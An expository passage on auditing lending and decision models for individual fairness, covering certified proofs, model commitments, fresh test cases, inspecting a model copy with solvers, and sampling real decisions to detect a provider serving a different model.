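A valid proof can also mislead if it covers only a fixed set of test cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a property proved on cases the provider already knew may not hold for new ones. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. They propose that the provider commit to its model first, and that the auditor then use fresh cases that are independent of the model and its training data. They do not count FairProof among the vulnerable schemes, because it produces a new proof for each user's application.

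All these schemes need the provider to cooperate by publishing the commitment, running special software and attaching a proof to its answers. The proofs also cover only the committed model, not any decision the provider makes before or after using it.

### Inspecting the model itself

An inspector who has a copy of the model no longer depends on the provider's answers. She can run millions of pairs without rate limits and without the provider noticing. She can also use a solver, as PyFair does, to look for a proof that no incoherent pair exists. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes how to start with a neural network that the program Fairify has proved individually fair and train it so that it stays individually fair on all inputs, tested or not.

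The inspector still has to confirm that users' decisions come from the same model as her copy. She can rerun real applications on her copy and compare the results with the decisions users received, as in Chockler and Halpern's check for undeclared inputs. If 2% of the decisions differ from her copy's results, checking 228 chosen at random gives her a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch. She should collect the decisions from users, because a dishonest provider could also alter its own records.

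Even an exact copy of the model may be only one part of the decision system. A lender may convert the application into other features before the model sees it, or apply a further rule to the model's score. The inspector therefore also needs the code for these steps to repeat the whole decision, from the application to the final label. Few testers other than regulators have a legal right to demand this code.
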